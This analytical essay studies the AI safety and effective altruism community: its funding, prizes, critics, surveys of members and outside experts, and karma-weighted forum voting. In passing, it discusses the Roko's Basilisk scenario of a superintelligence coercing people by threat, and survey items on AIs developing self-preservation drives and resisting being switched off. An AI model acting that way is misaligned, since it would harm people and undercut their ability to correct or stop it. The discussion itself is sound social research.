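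Scholars can cite a claim once it appears in a research paper. Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used money from the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to free themselves from teaching for a semester. They treated it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Their work would have appeared under a university's name, and an outsider might have taken it as a sign that academics had independently come to worry about AI. But the professors had probably not adopted ideas they ignored, so the money may have changed what they studied more than what they believed. Funding also does not fully determine scientific attention. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, calculates that research on the inner workings of AI models receives about 37 times the scientific attention that its grants would predict,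 while in governance funding outpaced publications.

Prizes are the clearest example of how a funder can set the terms of a debate. In 2022 the Future Fund published its own probabilities and offered $500,000 for any analysis that changed them enough. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2043 and a 60% chance that it arrives by 2100. It also gives a 15% chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of its potential. Entrants could win by moving the 15% down to 7% or up to 35%, or the 20% down to 10% or up to 45%.

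In Bayesian terms, the two upward moves multiply the odds by about 3.1 and 3.3, while the two downward moves each divide them by about 2.3. Winning by reassuring the fund therefore took somewhat weaker evidence than winning by alarming it, which counts against the idea that the contest only rewarded fear. But the contest made one funder's estimates the starting point for everyone else's arguments, and entrants won by persuading the fund, since nobody could wait until 2043 to see who was right. The fund asked entrants to post or link their work on the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, though it also accepted work published elsewhere. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

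Other contests are less even-handed. The EA Forum's *Prizes and contests* page lists a competition for creative work on the risks of superintelligence, which adds material on one side of the argument regardless of the evidence. The page also lists forecasting tournaments, in which entrants lose points for wrong answers.

### The researchers' standpoint and the members' answers

Ahmed had noticed the community while studying at Berkeley, as a tightly clustered group that was not yet mainstream. She began the study in 2022 because she expected Bankman-Fried's money to increase the community's influence. She does not claim to be neutral about that influence. When asked what she would tell policymakers, she warned against the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety and said that attention to speculative risks took time away from problems they could solve now.

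The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* that had a similar outlook. Its editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer science publications can say. They gathered papers that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the community or too sweeping about people. He took this as pressure against criticism, though the reviewers may also have been right. Like-minded authors who review one another run much the same risk that critics see in the AI safety forums.

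Such a standpoint matters little where readers can check the evidence, as with the rules of a public contest. It matters more when Ahmed says that she and her colleagues saw forum users advise one another to omit or play down a project's links to effective altruism. If this is common, outsiders will mistake connected sources for independent ones. Ahmed did not say how often she saw this, and some of the users may simply have wanted people to judge a project without the label.

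The study also lacks a comparison, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, including AI ethics researchers and activists, who work on harms that AI already causes. Many fields have forums, fellowships and prizes, so having all three does not show that the AI safety community is unusually closed. Later critics have sometimes claimed more than such a study can support. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study when describing an epistemic culture that drives "much of today's research and policymaking". Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community is influential, but a description of its practices cannot measure its share of all research and policy.

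The study drew little response on LessWrong. When a user posted the abstract and introduction there, one reader complained that the text was hard to read and did not make its main finding clear. The user replied that someone else had written the paper. Another comment concerned formatting, and nobody disputed or defended the thesis. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* takes the study more seriously. It accepts the concern that a close network relying on trust and reputation could become an intellectual monoculture, and proposes formal rules that would let outsiders check the network's claims.

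The community has changed since the study began. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, with half a dozen national institutes among the new funders. It also estimates that venture investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Governments and investors have different aims from philanthropists who share the community's moral outlook. But newcomers may still learn the subject from the same forums, even if a government pays their salaries.

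### Tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) compare effective altruism in three fields: neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. The paper combines three studies they had begun separately. The AI study drew on archives and 46 interviews, held between 2016 and 2021, with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. Taillandier added 15 more interviews for the joint paper.

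Effective altruists often rank causes by importance (how large a problem is), tractability (how much anyone can do about it) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). Taillandier and colleagues call making such rankings and estimates "philanthropic metric work" and argue that it lets people without formal training claim the expertise to direct money, sometimes against the judgement of established specialists. One interviewee said that hedge fund people had started the charity evaluator GiveWell, that philosophers had started another group and that Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school, "so, everybody is self-taught". The interviewee thought effective altruists had since largely made up for this lack of training.

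In global health these outsiders could draw on a large body of research. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated the value of an extra dollar for research on tropical diseases. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases. He grouped malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS with the neglected diseases, although campaigners had coined that label to distinguish other diseases from those three. Effective altruists could also be shown wrong. In 2012 the group Giving What We Can revised its estimate of the value of deworming pills after significant errors were found in the underlying figures. GiveWell later removed a leading deworming charity from its top recommendations.

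There was less evidence about cultured meat. The non-profit Good Food Institute, which promotes cultured meat, projected that it could compete with ordinary meat in about a decade, while Animal Charity Evaluators thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic. The evaluator called its own estimate of another group's cost-effectiveness "too speculative", but considered the technology a potentially powerful way to change the food system. Some scientists and founders in the field welcomed the money but resented the advice. One complained of people who sat in a room and justified their spending with "some little, tiny equation".

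AI safety had no established experts to consult or overrule. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He knew little about AI himself, so he looked to people who should know more, and found that few of them endorsed MIRI's mission and its ability to carry it out. By 2016 he thought that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought more about the question than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. He therefore gave much less weight to MIRI's lack of support from established experts.

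Both positions are reasonable ways to decide whom to trust, but they favour different people. Machine learning specialists may never have considered what would happen if their field succeeded, in which case their silence is weak evidence that there is no danger. The people who have thought longest about a danger are mostly those who already found it plausible. Open Philanthropy's first "shallow investigation" of the subject had the same bias, because it relied on informal talks with researchers and investors who had publicly warned of catastrophic risks. Talking to such people is a sensible way to decide whether a subject deserves a closer look, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Another Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in 2015 that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI.

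When evidence was short, people relied more on moral arguments. A graduate student in computer science told Taillandier that he had at first rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking more about the ethics of future populations convinced him. If a catastrophe would prevent an enormous number of future lives, even a small chance of stopping it can seem worth more than a well-tested malaria programme. This reasoning can motivate someone to work on a risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is more likely. A computer science professor gave a practical reason against working on AI safety. He said he would lose his funding if he worked on so "fringe" a subject, and could not support as many students.

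Some of the people Taillandier and colleagues interviewed had doubts. One called the large expected values in longtermist arguments "magic numbers", and a researcher at Open Philanthropy saw a disconnect between the movement's leaders, who had turned towards existential risk, and everyone else. These quotations show that doubts existed even at the organisations that directed the money, but not how many people shared them. Taillandier and colleagues are critical of wealthy donors' power, including in effective altruism, but they reject the view that the movement's turn to AI was irrational. They explain it as the outcome of disputes between people with different moral and economic expectations. Most of the AI interviews predate ChatGPT, and some interviewees may now have more evidence for their views or better reasons to doubt them.

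### Religious themes and Roko's Basilisk

Some critics call effective altruism a secular religion, and members have worried about the resemblance too. A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier he hoped longtermism was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". The anthropologist Beth Singler studies such resemblances, especially how apocalyptic stories shape what people expect of AI.

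The forums' most famous example is Roko's Basilisk, which a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that is otherwise benevolent but punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. The threat is meant to make people build it sooner. Once the AI exists, it would seem to gain nothing by punishing people for the past, so the argument also assumes that people can foresee whether the AI would carry out its threat, which would give it a reason to be the kind of AI that does. Yudkowsky considered the idea a possible information hazard, meaning that learning of it could do harm, and banned discussion of it on the site for five years.

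Several parts of this story resemble religious ideas. As in Pascal's wager, the threat of a terrible punishment outweighs doubts about whether the punisher exists. People who have never heard of the Basilisk are safe, much as under some Christian doctrines, people who never heard the gospel are spared. The ban also turned the idea into forbidden knowledge. But the ban does not show that Yudkowsky thought the argument sound, because a moderator can remove a bad argument that might frighten readers. Later accounts dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or unimportant. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what most LessWrong users believed.

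Singler's method does not require her to decide whether such beliefs are true. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) call their approach "ontologically neutral", meaning that they trace where ideas and images come from without settling whether the things described exist. Without deciding whether a chatbot was conscious, they traced its talk about its own consciousness and the fate of the universe to sacred texts, new religious movements, science fiction, the academic writing of small intellectual movements and little-known online communities.

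Readers who use religious comparisons against the AI safety community should show the same restraint. An astronomer who warned that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2040 would also be announcing a doomsday that few others had foreseen and calling on people to act before it was too late. Checking the asteroid's orbit would show whether the astronomer was right. A religious resemblance can at most help to explain why a belief attracts people. If the story would attract them whatever the evidence, an outsider can infer less from the number of believers. Showing this would require testing whether people accept a claim more readily when it comes in apocalyptic form, which can't be done by reading forum posts.

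### Criticism from inside

Some members criticise the content of the beliefs directly. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the field has adopted an anthropomorphism that "approaches dogma". He means the unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. Animals descend from creatures that had to survive as single bodies to reproduce, and AI systems have no such history. Although "dogma" is a religious word, Drexler's argument is about AI, and so is the usual reply. Defenders say that resources help with almost any goal, so a system need not resemble an animal to seek them.

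Other insiders question how the community forms its opinions. In *Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, a doctoral student at the Future of Humanity Institute questions whether deferring to the consensus of effective altruists is a good way to answer practical questions about society, and whether the EA Forum is a good tool for finding the truth. To stop readers from explaining the criticism away, the student first lists some credentials, including having mostly effective altruist friends, a good opinion of the Sequences, and a probability above 10% that AI will kill everyone. This suggests that the student expected readers to judge a critic partly by loyalty. In an essay singled out in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, another member describes short timelines as working "less as an argument than as a kind of psychological pressure".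 The writer fears that urgency is making the field elitist, with people competing for grants, jobs and places in shared houses.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is an interview project from inside the field. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked researchers what they expected to happen, which work would most reduce existential risk, whether that work could backfire, and what big mistakes the community had made or was still making. The interviewer also asked them to set aside other people's opinions as far as possible and answer from their own understanding, much as Aird had recommended. The questions changed gradually in response to participants' comments, which helped draw out ideas the interviewer had not anticipated but makes the answers hard to count.

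## Surveys of members and of other AI experts

The AI safety community has no list of members, so researchers cannot survey a random sample of it. The available surveys instead cover overlapping groups around it: effective altruists, users of LessWrong, readers of Astral Codex Ten, and alignment researchers who happened to see an invitation online. Other surveys cover AI experts who mostly do not belong to the community, and comparing the two sets of results can show where members' beliefs are unusual.

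### Who the members are

Effective altruists have surveyed their own movement since 2014. The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8% were men, 26.3% women and 4% non-binary. Three-quarters were white and 10.3% Asian, and the median age was 31. The movement has become somewhat more diverse. Men made up 75.9% of respondents in 2014, and white people made up 88.5% in 2017. But the share of women fell by three percentage points between 2022 and 2024.

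Respondents were also highly educated and mostly on the left. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common. 70% of respondents leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. Nearly half were vegan or vegetarian.

Just over a third of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. London had the largest share of any city, at 6.7%, followed by the San Francisco Bay Area at 5.7%, Washington at 3.8% and New York at 3.3%. Oxford's share was lower than New York's. Most respondents lived outside the major hubs, but the hubs had a disproportionate share of the most committed members. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, as did 49% in London.

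When the survey asked how people had first heard of effective altruism, 17.9% named a personal contact, 15.8% the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% a book, article or blog post. LessWrong had introduced 39.1% of respondents in the 2014 survey, but by 2024 its share was below 10%. Among highly engaged respondents, 60.9% said personal contact had helped to get them involved, compared with 26.5% of the others. These contacts may also have passed on their opinions.

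A volunteer runs an unofficial census of LessWrong users. The 2023 census had 558 respondents, nearly nine in ten of them male at birth. Half lived in the United States, and 57% worked or studied in computing. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel had brought 28.5% of respondents to the site, more than any other source, although he had finished it eight years earlier. About 38% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Most knew the community only through the internet, since 60% had never attended a LessWrong meetup and 82.5% had never visited the in-person community in California. For these users, shared reading is more likely than shared houses or workplaces to explain similar opinions.

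AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, ran two further surveys in 2024. One covered about 125 alignment researchers, and the other about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The alignment researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, and 18% helped lead an alignment organisation. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers had been in the field for two years or more.

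| | EA Survey, 2024 | LessWrong census, 2023 | AE Studio, effective altruists | AE Studio, alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 558 | about 250 | about 125 |
| Men | 69% | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Age | median 31 | median 29 | most over 30 | most under 30 |
| Politics | 70% lean left | 32% liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat | about 80% progressive | about 55% progressive |
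| Conservative or right-leaning | 4.5% | 2% | 2 people | 4 people |

The alignment researchers were more often male than the effective altruists and less often progressive. The political comparison is rough because the surveys used different categories. Conservatives were rare in every group, which could become a problem as more members go into policy work and need to persuade conservative politicians.

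### What members believe, and what they think others believe

In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause among EA Survey respondents. The priority they give to AI risk has risen steadily since then, and by 2024 the two causes were level, with about 70% of respondents rating each as a top or near-top priority for resources. AI risk was a top priority for 35%, and global health for 30%.

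The effective altruism movement has not converged on AI. When the survey asked people how they would divide the movement's resources, they gave on average about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes, which include AI, and 24% to animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, while less engaged ones gave 29.7%. Someone who meets effective altruists mainly at conferences or in AI safety offices would therefore tend to overestimate how much the whole movement cares about AI.

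Survey respondents were, on average, mildly against the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics instead of embracing contrarian views. Those who were against it tended to give AI risk a higher priority. Distrust of experts may make people more open to the case for AI risk, or people convinced of a danger that many experts dismissed may have lost some respect for those experts.

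LessWrong's census includes the question "By what year do you think the singularity will occur?" The median answer in 2023 was 2040, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2033 to 2060, so users of the same site who have read much of the same material can disagree by decades. The median in 2022 was earlier than about three-quarters of the answers from 2016. Far fewer people took part in 2022, so a change in who answered may explain part of the shift, but AI had also advanced a great deal in those six years.

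The wording of another question in the 2023 census makes its results ambiguous. The heading asked for the probability of a global catastrophe, but the text asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The median answer was 65%, which means respondents were moderately hopeful if they followed the text, but that most of them expected disaster if they followed the heading.

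AE Studio asked people what they believed and what they thought their community believed. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues would see alignment work as incompatible with making AI more capable, but most did not. And they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were that alignment would progress significantly before AGI arrives. They were much better at predicting which research their colleagues favoured. Testing models for dangerous abilities and studying their inner workings ranked highest, and more theoretical work ranked lowest.

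Mistakes of this kind matter in a community where many people defer to others. A newcomer who adopted a five-year timeline because they thought "the field" held it would be deferring to a majority that did not exist among these researchers. This could happen without anyone misleading the newcomer, because people who expect AGI soon may write about it more often than others do, which would make their view seem more common than it is.

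Another possible explanation is that the people who answered were unusual, in which case respondents may have described their community correctly but been wrong about the sample. This is a serious problem for AE Studio's most striking result about effective altruists. Respondents predicted that the movement would give AI risk an average score of 4.43 out of 5 for how promising it was, but their own scores averaged 3.84, and they found global health and animal welfare more promising. AE Studio asked them about the movement as a whole but had excluded everyone who did technical alignment work, the people most likely to put AI first. The larger EA Survey of the same year did not exclude them, and it found AI risk level with global health at the top, which is closer to the prediction.

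AE Studio gave a different explanation when a reader compared its results with an earlier EA Survey. It replied, under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that it had asked how promising each cause was, so people could call all of them very promising. The EA Survey asks how many resources each cause should get, which makes people think about trade-offs. Both explanations may be right. The timelines result avoids the problem of exclusion, because AE Studio was trying to reach alignment researchers in general, but it still depends on 125 people who chose to answer a forum post.

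### What other AI experts believe

AI experts outside the community have mostly not learned about the dangers of AI from the community's forums, so their opinions offer a partial check on its beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

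To find out what divides experts, Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned these into nine statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78%). Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Opinion was much more divided on whether AGI is too far away to worry about (42% agreed) and whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%).

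The 77% does not show a consensus that catastrophe is likely, because a person could think one very unlikely and still want the people who build AI to be concerned about it. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, if the same people answered both.

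Field found two clusters in the answers and called them "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned. Field grouped statements rather than people, linking two statements when the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With correlations of that size, many people could still hold some beliefs from each cluster, so the results do not show that experts have split into two camps.

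The differences between professions are larger, but they come from very few people. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7), which strongly suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Their average on the off switch was 1.29, which would mean that at least five of the seven chose the strongest disagreement. People who work on controlling AI can be expected to think it could be hard to control. Seven respondents, most of them from a single fellowship, can't show how far the whole field agrees.

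AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a much larger survey. Grace (2024) presented the results on the EA Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and according to Field, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Many AI researchers with no connection to LessWrong thus take the possibility seriously, although the typical estimate is far below Yudkowsky's near certainty. This makes it hard to argue that the fear exists only because members repeat it to one another. However, the experts may not have reached their estimates independently of the community, since its arguments had appeared in newspapers around the world by 2023.

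According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while they filled in the survey, to learn how they interpreted the questions. For several topics, it asks the same question in different ways, because earlier rounds had shown that apparently unimportant changes in wording affected the answers. It also keeps its questions almost identical between surveys so that it can measure changes over time.

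Careless comparisons between surveys can even reverse a result. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compared readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten with the American public and at first seemed to find that the readers were less concerned about AI. But the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, asked whether people worried that AI would take over many human jobs, while the blog's survey asked readers for their opinion on existential risk from AI. A person can easily have one worry without the other. Similarly, the EA Survey's ratings of how many resources AI risk should get are weak evidence of how likely members think a catastrophe is.

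### Does learning about AI safety make people more worried?

Field's respondents knew much less about AI safety than about machine learning. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the argument that resources and survival help with almost any goal. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract wrongly reports that only 21% had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

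The relation is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in this belief (the square of the correlation). The relation looks stronger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but that comparison rests on few people. Only 23% of respondents, about 25 people, were familiar with it. Of these, 15%, or about four people, thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

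A correlation also cannot show which came first. Reading about alignment may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, could produce much of the correlation on their own. Field recruited most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey. An easy check would be to recalculate the correlation without the safety researchers.

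Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor measure of having thought about the danger. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though far fewer knew the term for this idea. Many of the experts did not know specialist terms from their own field either. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory. A test of terms from the alignment literature partly measures who has read that community's writing. The clearest example is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Only 8% knew it well or fairly well, and someone could accept or reject the case for AI risk without it.

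Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to the question. A computer randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, a dramatic account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Because the assignment was random, people's earlier interest in the subject could not explain a difference between the groups.

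Concern rose slightly on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly work better than the *Wired* article. Respondents liked Russell's text best. The result is weak evidence against the idea that experts would change their minds if they heard the arguments. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups that small would reveal only a large effect. Reading a text for less than five minutes is also very different from taking a course for months or spending years among colleagues who discuss the subject every day.

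The EA Survey has the same ambiguity. High engagement was the strongest predictor of how people ranked the causes, and engaged members gave AI risk more weight. They may have learned to worry about it from other members, but the cause a person favours also affects how involved they become. Someone who cares most about malaria can donate every month without meeting another effective altruist, while someone who wants to work on AI safety needs training, colleagues and a job, which the movement helps to provide. The survey is also consistent with this explanation. Among less engaged respondents, 37.8% did good mainly by donating, compared with 17.4% of the highly engaged, who more often worked full time on a cause.

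Experience with AI may persuade people more than arguments do. According to Field, the release of ChatGPT changed how researchers judged progress towards human-level AI. The dates predicted in LessWrong's census also became earlier as AI improved.

Organisers of AI safety courses could settle much of this. Many have more applicants than places, so they could admit some of the suitable applicants by lottery and survey everyone a year later. Because all of them would have been interested enough to apply, a difference in belief between those who won a place and those who did not would be an effect of the course. This comparison would not show whether the course had taught them something true. Good arguments and social pressure can both change minds, so the organisers would also need to test whether participants could explain the best objections.

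### Who does not answer

LessWrong's census counts only the users who see it and decide to take part. It had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. When participation changes this much, a trend in the answers may only reflect a change in who gave them. In 2023 the organiser had the census advertised in different places on different days to see where responses came from. Some answers are not serious. When the 2023 census asked for the probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, two people put it at practically 100%. Medians are safer than averages for such data, because a few absurd answers hardly affect them.

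The EA Survey has also had fewer respondents recently. About 3,250 people answered its question on gender in 2022 and about 1,900 in 2024, a fall of 41%. This makes changes in percentages harder to interpret. For example, the share of respondents on the centre-left rose between 2022 and 2024, but one reader calculated that their number fell by about 300. The share may have risen because other people stopped answering, rather than because the movement attracted more people on the centre-left. The drop in responses does not prove that the movement shrank, since only about 1,600 people had answered in 2020.

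Where respondents find the link to the EA Survey also affects its results. In 2024, 18.5% came through 80,000 Hours. If they are excluded, the share who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%. Excluding those who came through Astral Codex Ten nearly halves that blog's share, from 8.4% to 4.6%. The true figures are unknown because nobody knows how many effective altruists never saw the survey. Its organisers suspect that less engaged people are less likely to take part. Since those people also give AI risk a lower priority, the survey probably overstates support for AI work among everyone who sympathises with the movement.

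A larger sample does not correct for who chooses to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports on 5,975 respondents, about ten times as many as the LessWrong census had in 2023. That makes random error small, but readers who were unwilling to fill in a long questionnaire are missing from the results and may think differently.

Surveys of outside experts start from a list of names, so at least the researchers know how many people did not reply. About 15% of those invited answered the AI Impacts survey that Grace presented. A reader objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened it, and would have answered differently if they had. Suppose that 40% of respondents gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance, and that people with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then only 25% of those invited would hold it. If they were half as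 likely to reply, the true share would be 57%. The responses alone cannot establish which figure is closer to the truth, but AI Impacts tries to reduce the problem by paying respondents, which gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

Field's survey had a response rate of about 10% from 1,090 invitations, and the 77% of respondents who thought researchers should be concerned were about 85 people. The share among everyone invited would be 8% if all the non-respondents disagreed with them and 98% if all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data don't rule out a figure well below or above 77%. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond, and reports academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately to reduce this bias. That helps with differences between the professions but cannot correct for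 academics who ignored the email because they thought the subject silly.

Surveys of community members and of AI experts may both make concern about AI look more common than it is, because the most involved members and the most interested experts are more likely to respond. Comparing the two does not remove this error. A gap between members and experts is easier to trust when it is large and appears on identically worded questions, but few surveys so far have asked both groups the same questions.

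### Different people and different opinions

Survey respondents' backgrounds vary much less than some of their opinions. Most are young, white, male and left of centre or libertarian. Yet effective altruists split an imaginary budget almost evenly between present-day people and longtermist causes, and their answers on whether the very long-term future matters most clustered around agreement and disagreement. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. An even larger share thought current research was not on track to solve alignment.

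Background could still affect what people think. AE Studio found that women in alignment research were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also more likely to want other disciplines involved, and less likely to think that researchers need a degree in a subject like computer science or mathematics. If these differences are real, researchers might define the alignment problem differently if more of them were women. But men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among about 125 respondents, so the comparison depends on roughly a dozen women.

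Whether more varied recruits would widen the debate depends on what people disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied this in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into five types of premises: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models also filled in unstated premises that an argument needed. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

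The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are at opposite ends of the debate. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. In their interviews, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and they agreed on what current AI can do, but they disagreed about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argued that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that a personal AI assistant would block manipulation by hostile AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, it would require extremely complex software that never contains an error, and there would be no second chance.

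Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern across the debate on existential risk. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers, and 82% of the pairs had contradictory conclusions. The differences came mainly from forecasts and claims about causes, whereas values and definitions played a much larger part in the debate about AI companions. Optimists and pessimists on the same topic relied on a similar mix of premises, which counts against the common suspicion that one side argues from facts and the other from moral feeling.

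This makes Field's explanation from unfamiliarity look incomplete, since some of the best-known sceptics have heard the arguments many times and reject particular steps. The study is limited because a podcast host chose the speakers, people do not always give their real reasons in public, and the language models had to supply at least one premise for 76% of the conclusions. But if disputes over extinction do depend on forecasts and causes, recruiting people who know other things about how technologies develop, spread and fail would test the community's main claims better than recruiting people with other moral or political views. Surveys that record only gender, nationality and politics do not measure these differences in knowledge.

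## Forum votes, citations and peer review

Surveys record what people in and around the community believe, but not how a particular claim reached them. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, votes strongly affect which claims reach readers. A post's score, called karma, helps determine how many people see it. The points also go to the author, whose own votes then count for more.

### How votes rank a post

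In LessWrong's published rules, jimrandomh and other users explain that an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote, which is worth one point from a newcomer, six at 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000, 13 at 100,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same figures.

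Suppose twenty newcomers like an essay that attacks a popular approach to alignment, and each gives it one point. Three established users prefer an essay that defends the approach, and they cast strong votes for it. One has 5,000 karma and the other two have 10,000 each, so their votes are worth 8, 9 and 9 points. The defence leads by 26 to 20, although nearly seven times as many people voted for the attack. If the three also cast strong votes against the attack, its score falls to −6. Ordinary votes from the same three users would have given the defence only 6 points and lowered the attack's score to 14.

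Established users get most of their influence from strong votes, and each decides how often to use them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Vote strength*, one user admitted to strong upvoting more than before and called it a bad habit. Another recalled that votes were weighted partly to stop a rush of newcomers from overwhelming the site and its culture. EA Forum users have also argued about vote weighting. One wrote in *Vote power should scale with karma* that it helps keep moderation manageable. Another complained that in threads on animal welfare, a couple of heavy downvotes can quickly bury a reasonable comment.

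A critic in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* thought it obvious that giving insiders up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders would encourage groupthink. Another participant pointed out that this gap was theoretical on that site, because nobody there had reached 25,000 karma and strong votes were therefore limited to nine points. Defenders of the system also stress that extra voting power becomes harder to earn, since a user who goes from 1,000 to 100,000 karma only raises their strong vote from six points to 13. But this defence addresses differences among established users, while a newcomer's strong vote grows sixfold over the first 1,000 karma. *Revisiting the karma system* says its own author's strong vote was worth five points after fewer than a dozen posts, and calls this far too much.

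Weighting votes by karma would improve a ranking if users with more karma are better judges. But users earn karma when other users like what they write, and nobody can yet check most claims about advanced AI. Someone with 50,000 karma is good at writing what LessWrong readers value, which may or may not include being right. Later readers also see the score from earlier votes, so a few heavily weighted early votes could start an information cascade. The forums could find out how much the weighting matters by recounting old votes at one point each and checking which posts would have ranked differently.

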